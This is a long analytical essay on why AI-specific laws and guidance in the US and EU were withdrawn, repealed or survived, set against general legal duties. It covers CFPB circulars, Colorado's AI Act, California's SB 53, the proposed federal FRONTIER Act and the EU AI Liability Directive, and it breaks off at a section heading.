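The CFPB's withdrawal of Circular 2022-03 changed very little law, because the duty it described comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it. Under both, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific and accurate reasons. In the circular, the CFPB concluded that this duty applies whatever technology the lender uses, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own model. A lender may use a second program to estimate why the model rejected someone, but it must be able to show that the estimate is accurate. The CFPB left the requirement to give reasons in place when it withdrew the circular, although it rewrote the regulation's treatment of credit discrimination in 2026.

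The duties behind the EEOC's withdrawn documents also remain in force, but employers lost useful guidance. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to represent employers, told Cullen that businesses rely on informal guidance most when courts have not yet addressed an issue. Adam Forman, a lawyer who advises businesses on AI at work, recommended that employers keep consulting the documents.

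Circular 2024-06 is a harder case because lawyers disagreed about whether the older duty covered algorithmic scores of workers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people rights over reports that others compile about them, such as the right to dispute errors. The CFPB argued that many of these scores count as such reports. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) objects that the bureau was trying, on its own authority, to overturn guidance that the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2011. Workers can still sue under the statute, but they now have to persuade a court of the CFPB's broader reading without a federal agency's published support.

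For federal contractors, a general nondiscrimination duty ended before the AI guidance that applied it. Perkins Coie explained that the guidance carried out an instruction in Executive Order 14110 and applied the nondiscrimination duties of Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order on contractors. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 and Executive Order 11246 the next day, but the AI guidance stayed online for at least ten more days. Contractors still have to obey Title VII, like other employers, but they no longer have to write affirmative action programs, which the rules under the 1965 order had required of most contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more.

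The revocation of Executive Order 14110 had the greatest effect where no older duty existed. No general statute required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the federal government, so that obligation ended with the order.

### The AI rules that survived

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued a memorandum on how agencies may use AI themselves. The memorandum outlasted the order behind it, but Executive Order 14179 required OMB to revise it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) formally rescinded and replaced it on April 3, 2025, after about a year, so by the text measure it was another short-lived AI document.

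Most of the old memorandum's substance remained, however. Each agency must still name a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of its AI uses. The new memorandum merges the old categories of AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety into one category, "high-impact" AI. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and allow for human intervention. An agency that exempts a system from some of these requirements must now disclose the exemption publicly. A companion memorandum on buying AI is stricter than its predecessor in one respect, because it bars vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent.

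Some of the substance changed. The new list of high-impact uses omits election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent, and the compliance deadline moved from December 1, 2024 to April 2026.

Russell Vought signed the new memorandum as OMB director and, less than six weeks later, withdrew the two AI circulars as the CFPB's acting director. His general view of AI rules therefore cannot explain why one set survived and the other did not. A legal requirement may explain the difference. A footnote in the memorandum cites the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue such a memorandum, whereas no statute required the CFPB to publish either circular.

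The statute doesn't fully explain the result, because OMB could have met the requirement with much weaker safeguards. Political support probably helped, since Trump had signed an order on trustworthy government AI in 2020 and Biden's memorandum built on it. The rules also bind federal agencies directly and private companies only through federal contracts, so few companies had a strong reason to oppose them.

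The rules have affected agencies unevenly. When the deadline passed on April 3, 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems already in use, and had exempted four others by retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage. The Energy Department reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no updated inventories and did not answer. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system cannot sue under it.

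### Withdrawals that had nothing to do with AI

The two AI circulars were part of a larger withdrawal. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) lists 67 documents, and only two have titles that mention algorithms. Most of the others have no connection with AI and cover subjects such as overdraft fees, medical debt and car repossession. A few are relevant to automated lending, including a circular on the sample forms that lenders use to explain a denial.

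The bureau gave three reasons for the withdrawals, none of them about technology. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It was cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for interpretations. It also thought nobody could have relied heavily on documents that were generally not binding. The bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", since it might reissue some documents after a review.

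The 65 documents on the list whose titles did not mention algorithms had a median age of about 35 months, almost exactly the age of Circular 2022-03. Sixteen of them were at least ten years old. Three circulars appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on the same day in June 2022. One concerned complex algorithms, one concerned false claims of federal deposit insurance, and one set up the system of circulars. All three later ended on the same day.

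Morgan Lewis identified at least 33 documents that the bureau kept, including a December 2024 circular on credit card rewards, which makes about 100 with the 67 withdrawn. If the bureau had chosen 67 of 100 documents at random, there would have been about a 45 percent chance of withdrawing both AI circulars. Their withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that they were at greater risk because they named algorithms, although two documents are too few to rule that out.

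The EEOC similarly removed other guidance when it took down its AI pages in late January 2025. Most of those first removals concerned protections for LGBTQ workers, according to Foley & Lardner (2025). The agency's April 2024 guidance on workplace harassment lasted until January 22, 2026, about 21 months, which is close to the average for the six AI documents. A federal court in Texas had already struck out the guidance's sections on sexual orientation and gender identity in May 2025.

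The harassment guidance stayed up a year longer than the AI documents because the commissioners had approved it, so rescinding it took another vote, and the EEOC did not have enough members to hold one for much of 2025. According to Paretti's *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment*, Andrea Lucas, who became acting chair in January 2025, signaled almost at once that she wanted to rescind or revise the guidance when she had the votes. The AI documents were "technical assistance", which the agency took down without a vote. The EEOC's strategic enforcement plan, which listed AI hiring tools as a priority, also required a vote to change and stayed in place through the January 2025 removals. The agency has since issued a new National Enforcement Plan, according to Seyfarth Shaw.

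The EEOC's rescission of its 1979 affirmative action guidelines had a more direct legal effect than the removal of the AI pages. Title VII had given employers a defense if they relied on the guidelines in good faith. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* explains that employers can no longer use that defense for decisions made after the rescission. Supreme Court rulings that allow some voluntary affirmative action plans still stand.

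The 1965 order on contractors shows the effect of legal form most directly, because the same general duty existed in both an executive order and regulations. After Trump revoked the order, the Labor Department still had to repeal the regulations under it. It published a proposal on July 1, 2025, and OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) took effect on October 26, 2026, 21 months after the order had ended. Only the text of the regulations survived in the meantime, because Trump had told the office to immediately stop enforcing the affirmative action requirements.

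These cases suggest that legal form and the change of president explain most of the reversals. General guidance was withdrawn along with AI guidance, and Trump revoked a general order a day after he revoked the AI order. Of the 78 items he revoked on his first day, 45 dated from 2021 and had lasted more than three years. Biden's AI order did not last as long because he signed it later.

Still, Executive Order 14179 singled out AI policies for review, and the EEOC and the Labor Department acted within days. A document that names AI is easy to find in such a review, while a general document that also covers software may escape notice. But Trump also singled out diversity programs and protections based on gender identity, so the risk may come from addressing any subject that the parties dispute. The CFPB withdrawal did not target AI, so it offers a better test of whether naming a technology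 matters by itself. There, the AI documents did no worse than most of the others.

### AI rules proposed and then dropped

Courts and agencies have sometimes proposed an AI rule, dropped it and continued to apply an older one. How well the older rule substitutes for the dropped one depends on how much of the same conduct it covers.

Existing legal duties almost fully covered lawyers who file briefs citing cases that an AI system invented. In November 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt the rule. It reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings and warned that using AI would be no excuse.

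Other courts were already punishing such filings under ordinary rules. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for standing by cases that ChatGPT had invented. He relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the appeals court in New York referred a lawyer for possible discipline over an invented case and said that lawyers didn't need a special AI rule to tell them their filings must be accurate. A certificate might have prevented some mistakes by reminding lawyers to check their citations, but their duty to check is the same whether a chatbot or an assistant made the error.

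The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, dropped a proposed rule whose subject overlapped much less with existing law. In July 2023 it proposed new duties for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics or AI when they deal with investors. The aim was to stop firms from using the technology to steer investors toward choices that benefit the firm at the investors' expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). The proposal never took effect. The SEC (2025) withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 others, in another bulk withdrawal.

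The SEC brought AI cases under general fraud law. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The cases continued under the new administration. In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers actually processed by hand.

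These cases involved lies about AI, whereas the proposed rule addressed conflicts of interest, which can arise even when a firm is honest. If a trading app truthfully tells customers that it uses AI, and the AI learns to send alerts that make them trade more often, which earns the firm money, the fraud theory used against Nate would not apply. Investment advisers owe their clients a general duty of loyalty, and brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. But a broker could argue that an alert is not a recommendation, and the proposed rule would have made that argument much less useful.

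The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, relied on an older statute to address deceptive AI content, though the statute covers only a small part of the problem. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to write a rule on such content in campaign advertising. The FEC declined in September 2024 and issued an interpretation stating that its existing statute on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses. The statute bars candidates and their agents from falsely presenting themselves as acting for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. A campaign that openly puts its own name on a fake video of an opponent might violate neither provision.

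The FEC's interpretation did not tie the law to one technology, but the commission needs a quorum of four commissioners to approve enforcement action, and it lost that quorum in the spring of 2025. The ban on misrepresentation remained law, but the commission could not penalize a campaign for violating it until new members restored the quorum.

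## State AI laws and the federal attempts to override them

The federal AI documents that ended in 2025 were orders and guidance, and their weak legal form may explain why they didn't last. State AI laws are fairer to compare with general duties because they are statutes, which a governor cannot revoke alone. Their record is mixed. Colorado repealed the country's first comprehensive AI statute before it applied to anyone, while California's law on the most capable AI models has been in force since January 2026. Since May 2025, members of Congress have also repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, with proposals that would mostly leave general state law in place.

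### Colorado's AI Act, from signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, on May 17, 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that were a substantial factor in a decision about someone's job, loan, housing, insurance, health care or similar opportunity. Companies that built these systems and companies that used them (which the act called deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That term included unintended effects, so the act turned the idea behind disparate impact into a duty to look for problems in advance. A deployer was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management program, assessed each system's impact every year and met the act's other requirements.

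According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, Polis objected to the Colorado AI Act's "complex compliance regime" even as he signed it, and he soon formed a working group to propose changes. The act's duties were due to apply on February 1, 2026, more than 20 months after he signed it, which gave opponents time to bring it back to the legislature. In August 2025, after talks on a broader rewrite failed, legislators used a special session to move the date to June 30, 2026.

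In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block enforcement of Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, this was the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general then agreed with xAI to hold off on enforcement, and the court ordered him not to open even an investigation until it had ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. In that order, the court did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

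Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, after both chambers passed it by overwhelming majorities. The old act had been law for three days less than two years, and its duties were still 47 days from taking effect.

Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the repeal was probably a response to industry opposition, the lawsuit and President Trump's hostility to state AI laws. But the lawsuit and the federal pressure came late. The governor had asked for amendments two years earlier, and legislators had postponed the act months before xAI sued. The act looks like the weakly supported statute in Foster's model, which later politicians abandon because its backers cannot keep up the pressure that got it passed.

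### What Colorado removed and what it kept

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; older discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | A standing program and yearly impact assessments | None |
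| Reports to the attorney general | Any algorithmic discrimination the company discovers | None |
| Notice | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Reasons for an adverse decision | The decision and the technology's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correction and review | Correction of data; an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |
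| Enforcement | Attorney general only, up to $20,000 per violation | The same, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| Start | February 1, 2026, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The 2024 act already included human review as part of an appeal, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it as new in 2026. The 2026 act defines the review in more detail. The reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and the authority to overturn the decision, and may not simply defer to the software.

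The new act leaves the term "artificial intelligence" out of its central definition and drops the phrase "high-risk". Levi and Ghaemmaghami attribute this to a wish to keep the act from being labeled an AI law. The act is still an AI-specific rule under the trigger test.

State and federal discrimination law still apply to software in Colorado, even though the state removed the duty of care. The new act also sets rules for lawsuits under the state discrimination law. Courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and a developer is generally not liable when a deployer uses the system in a way the developer did not intend. A contract cannot shift one company's liability for discrimination to the other.

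Colorado's 2026 act dropped the 2024 act's duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains. Suppose a landlord's scoring tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group at twice the usual rate. The 2024 act would have required the landlord to check for such effects every year. Under the 2026 act, each rejected applicant gets an explanation and can ask for a human review, but no one has to calculate the rejection rates that would reveal the pattern. The general duty not to discriminate survives, but applicants will find violations harder to prove.

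If each person counts as a separate violation, a company that fails to notify 500 applicants faces up to $10 million in penalties. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to correct a fixable problem, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. No private plaintiff can sue under the act.

Some existing general duties also make the Colorado act's new duty easier to meet. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that certain lenders can adapt notices that federal law already requires instead of sending a second set. Repealing the act would change little for those lenders.

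The April court order covers any replacement that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session. xAI signaled that it would challenge the new act too, and it had until June 11, 2026 to file its motion. The attorney general must finish rules on the content of the notices by January 1, 2027.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

California and New York instead regulated a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, or steps of arithmetic, and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties, and the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have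 had to be able to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, get a yearly outside audit.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting.

Exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and must tell the state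 about serious safety incidents.

SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer that promises two rounds of testing and does only one breaks the law, but it would not have if it had promised only one. SB 1047 would have let a court ask whether one round was enough, which is close to the question in an ordinary negligence case.

New York loosened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before the law's duties took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties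 by 90 percent.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
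| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Applies from January 1, 2027 |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could treat that as a minor cost, although an enforcement case might damage its reputation.

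SB 53 has applied for only eleven months, too short a time to show how strictly California will enforce it. At least one watchdog group has accused a developer of breaking it. The RAISE Act has no enforcement record yet. Illinois also passed a frontier AI bill shortly before Congress took up the subject in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Whether lighter duties explain survival

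Politicians in California, New York and Colorado all rejected a general standard of care for AI and accepted disclosure rules. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's leaders took the ban on unreasonable risk out of the RAISE Act, and Colorado repealed its duty of reasonable care. California's case is the most informative because the same governor considered both SB 1047 and SB 53. His stated objection to size thresholds applied equally to SB 53, but he signed it. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to him than its threshold, although the bill also followed the advice of an expert group he convened after the veto.

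The laws also differ in how many businesses they burden. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to a handful of frontier developers. Colorado's 2024 act covered employers, lenders, insurers, landlords and hospitals, along with their software suppliers, and critics argued that it would burden small firms most. Although frontier developers alone bear SB 53's costs, several had little reason to fight it because they had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic, one of the largest, endorsed the bill.

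Timing also helped SB 53. It applied three months after Newsom signed it, while Colorado's act was due to apply after 20 months. The longer delay was meant to give companies time to prepare, but it also left legislators time to repeal the act before any company had paid for compliance or any applicant had used the new rights.

A tally of enacted laws makes California's approach to AI look more stable than it was. Newsom vetoed the strict bill, SB 1047, before the state enacted the weaker SB 53, so the tally omits that retreat and SB 53 looks durable. The same kind of retreat counts as a repeal in Colorado, which had already enacted its strict version. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California's legislature might have cut it back in 2025 or 2026, and the tally would include a reversal there too.

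There are too few laws to separate the effect of lighter duties from the effects of narrower coverage and shorter delay. The cases still weaken the idea that AI-specific statutes fail simply because they name AI. SB 53 uses the term throughout, while the Colorado act that replaced the state's 2024 act avoids it and still faces a challenge.

### Other delays and losses in court

California also postponed the start of its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The act requires large providers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio that their systems make. In 2025, Utah narrowed its 2024 law on disclosing the use of generative AI, so that most businesses have to disclose it only when a customer clearly asks. Utah also extended the law's expiry date that year, from 2025 to 2027.

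Courts have been hardest on laws about deceptive political content. California's AB 2839, which Newsom signed in September 2024, banned certain deceptive AI images and recordings in election material. A federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later and struck it down in August 2025 because it restricted more speech than the First Amendment allows. The same judge struck down AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230. That 1996 federal statute, which does not mention AI, protects websites from liability for what their users post.

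General law about false statements is safer from constitutional challenge partly because courts have already narrowed it. A politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, a limit the Supreme Court developed from 1964 onward. AB 2839 was new, and courts had not narrowed it in this way. A candidate harmed by a fake video can still sue for defamation, but usually only after the election.

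Disclosure rules have held up better. In December 2025 xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. These examples don't show how often state AI laws fail, because disputed laws attract attention and lawsuits while the others stay in force.

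### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress first came close to overriding state AI laws in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most rules on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. Unlike preemption, such a moratorium suspends the states' authority for a time and need not put a federal standard in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). The House bill contained no comparable federal duties, so it would have removed most AI-specific rules without replacing them.

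The House version of the moratorium exempted requirements in generally applicable laws that treated AI in the same way as comparable systems. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with further exceptions for subjects such as child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness. A state law in those fields would still have lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have overridden some general duties. For example, a state privacy law that limits the collection of personal data applies to every business, but it may burden AI developers more than most because they collect so much. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

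Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress still left preemption out of the annual defense bill, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

A president cannot cancel a state statute, so the executive order relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state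 laws that require changes to truthful AI output. Finally, it called for White House officials to draft legislation.

Disagreement with the president's policy does not invalidate a state law, so the task force has to give a court legal grounds, such as a violation of the Constitution or a conflict with an existing federal statute. A lawsuit can still influence a legislature without producing a ruling, as the Colorado case may have done. California and New York kept their frontier AI laws despite the president's order. If a later president revokes the order, that will not restore the duties Colorado repealed.

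The White House sent its legislative framework to Congress in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would let states enforce laws of general applicability, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. States would also keep control over data center zoning and their own use of AI. The framework would bar them from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

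Another of the framework's recommendations would limit general law by stopping states from penalizing developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. Negligence law sometimes holds a company responsible for failing to guard against misuse it could foresee. A court would have to decide whether damages in such a case were a protected application of general law or a forbidden penalty.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

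In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with what Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) calls the "federalization" of three states' frontier laws.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before making the model available, such as training it, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe to release. The preemption clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not repeal any state law, so California could presumably resume enforcing SB 53 after that. The draft's system of licensed outside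 auditors would expire on the same date.

Reactions to the draft differed over how much authority the states would lose. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could displace the three frontier laws but would leave state chatbot laws in place. Critics in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected to replacing state minimum standards with a federal maximum. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, favored narrower preemption together with stronger federal authority.

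Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Its duties come in three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

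- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to, must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A company that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
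- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed auditor must continuously assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

Each violation of these duties could cost up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days based on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days based on a full one. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day. The bill's duties are heavier than those in the state laws it would displace, since neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires an audit. However, the bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protection, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

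The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### What the savings clauses spare

The June draft's savings clause protects state laws "of general applicability" and every remedy under state common law, or court-made law. It also protects state laws on what happens once a model is available, even if they name AI. The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It exempts generally applicable laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws that protect minors, and rules on a state's own use of AI.

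| State law | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework | Displaced for three years | Displaced |
| AB 2013's duty to describe training data | Displaced for three years, as Roll Call reads it | Probably spared |
| Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions | Probably spared | Probably spared |
| General discrimination and consumer protection law | Spared | Spared |
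| Negligence suits against developers | Spared | Probably spared |

Both versions would therefore preempt the state AI laws that have been most stable so far, but not the kind of law that Colorado cut back. An AI rule's exposure to preemption depends on whether it governs building or using a model, while general duties are safe in either case.

The June draft's wording left some uncertainty even about SB 53. A company writes its safety framework before release, but many incidents happen afterward, so California could have argued that the draft did not preempt its incident-reporting rules. The FRONTIER Act removes that argument by naming incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the act's targets, although the act's ban on "new" obligations could be read to spare existing laws.

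It is also unclear which laws are "generally applicable". Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds little agreement except that such a law does not single out AI. SB 53 would almost certainly fail that test. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is harder to classify because it bans unauthorized copying of an artist's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it because of AI. Bullock also asks whether the term covers laws that were not written with AI in mind but burden it more than other technologies. He found no court decisions that settle these questions and expects courts to disagree.

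Under the June draft, the answer would matter less for the ELVIS Act, because its rules on distributing or using voice software cover activities after deployment. It would matter more for a general law that affects training, such as a state privacy law that limits the personal data a developer may collect.

Federal law has preempted even general state laws in other industries. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general wanted to use general deception laws against misleading fare advertisements. The Supreme Court held that a federal statute preempting state laws "relating to" airline rates also covered general laws.

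Even an explicit savings clause may not protect common-law suits from federal preemption. The federal auto safety statute provided that meeting a federal standard did not excuse a manufacturer from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her suit 5 to 4, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict for her would have undermined that choice. If the Commerce Department deliberately gave AI developers a choice of safeguards, a developer that picked a permitted one could raise the same defense in a negligence case.

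The June draft also limited general law directly. Its protection of common-law remedies applies only to the preemption section, and another section would make licensed auditors immune from suits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury from willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an auditor carelessly approved a model that then helped someone carry out an attack, the victims could sue the developer for negligence but not the auditor. Trahan's office lists no such immunity in its summary of the FRONTIER Act.

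### The turn to floor preemption

In November 2026 the FRONTIER Act turned to floor preemption. The Center for American Progress had cited the Clean Air Act as a model for this approach because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections.

For example, if the federal statute gave developers seven days to report an incident, it would override California's usual 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour deadline. The bill as introduced would override both.

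Other comparisons are harder because a state law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose two companies have each trained a model above the computing threshold. The first earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. It must meet all of SB 53's duties but falls below the federal tier that requires a safety framework. The second has earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI development over the same three years. It would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A court might therefore have to compare the laws duty by duty, or even company by company.

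A federal floor would also make the frontier duties more durable. Under a federal ceiling, a single later act of Congress could weaken the federal duties and keep the states from filling the gap. With a floor, California and New York could still enforce stricter rules, and opponents would have to get the rules weakened in each state as well as in Washington.

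## The European Union: AI rules postponed, product liability extended

On September 28, 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives on liability for harm. The AI Liability Directive was written for AI, and the other revised the Product Liability Directive, a general law from 1985. Because they shared a source, a date and a legal form, they come closer than any of the American cases to isolating the effect of making a rule specific to AI. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and covers products marketed after December 8, 2026. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in October 2025.

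### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's milder draft kept each country's fault-based law and eased the burden of proof, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's page tracking the proposal.

Under fault-based law, a victim has to prove that the defendant was at fault, that the fault affected what the AI system produced, and that this output caused the damage. The effect of the fault on the output is often the hardest to prove because it happens inside the system. The draft would have let courts presume this effect if it was reasonably likely and the victim proved the other two elements. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption.

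Suppose an employer feeds a résumé-screening program data that the program's instructions prohibit, and the program rejects a qualified applicant. If national law allowed a claim for the lost job, the applicant would have had to prove the misuse and the loss, but not how the misuse changed her score.

Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

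Both tools depended on the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, which lawmakers were still negotiating. The act would define "high-risk", and for high-risk systems the draft directive counted only breaches of certain AI Act duties as a developer's fault. Parliament therefore suspended work on the directive until the AI Act was finished, and the Commission sent an updated draft in July 2024. Two months later, Parliament's research service published a study recommending that a regulation on liability for software in general replace the AI directive.

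By then the proposal had few strong supporters. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that diplomats from the member states had been indifferent to it from the start. On February 11, 2025, the Commission listed it for withdrawal, citing the lack of agreement on a final text. Axel Voss, the center-right German who led Parliament's work on it, warned of a "Wild West" in AI liability. But Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025, about three years after proposing it.

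### What the revised product liability law covers

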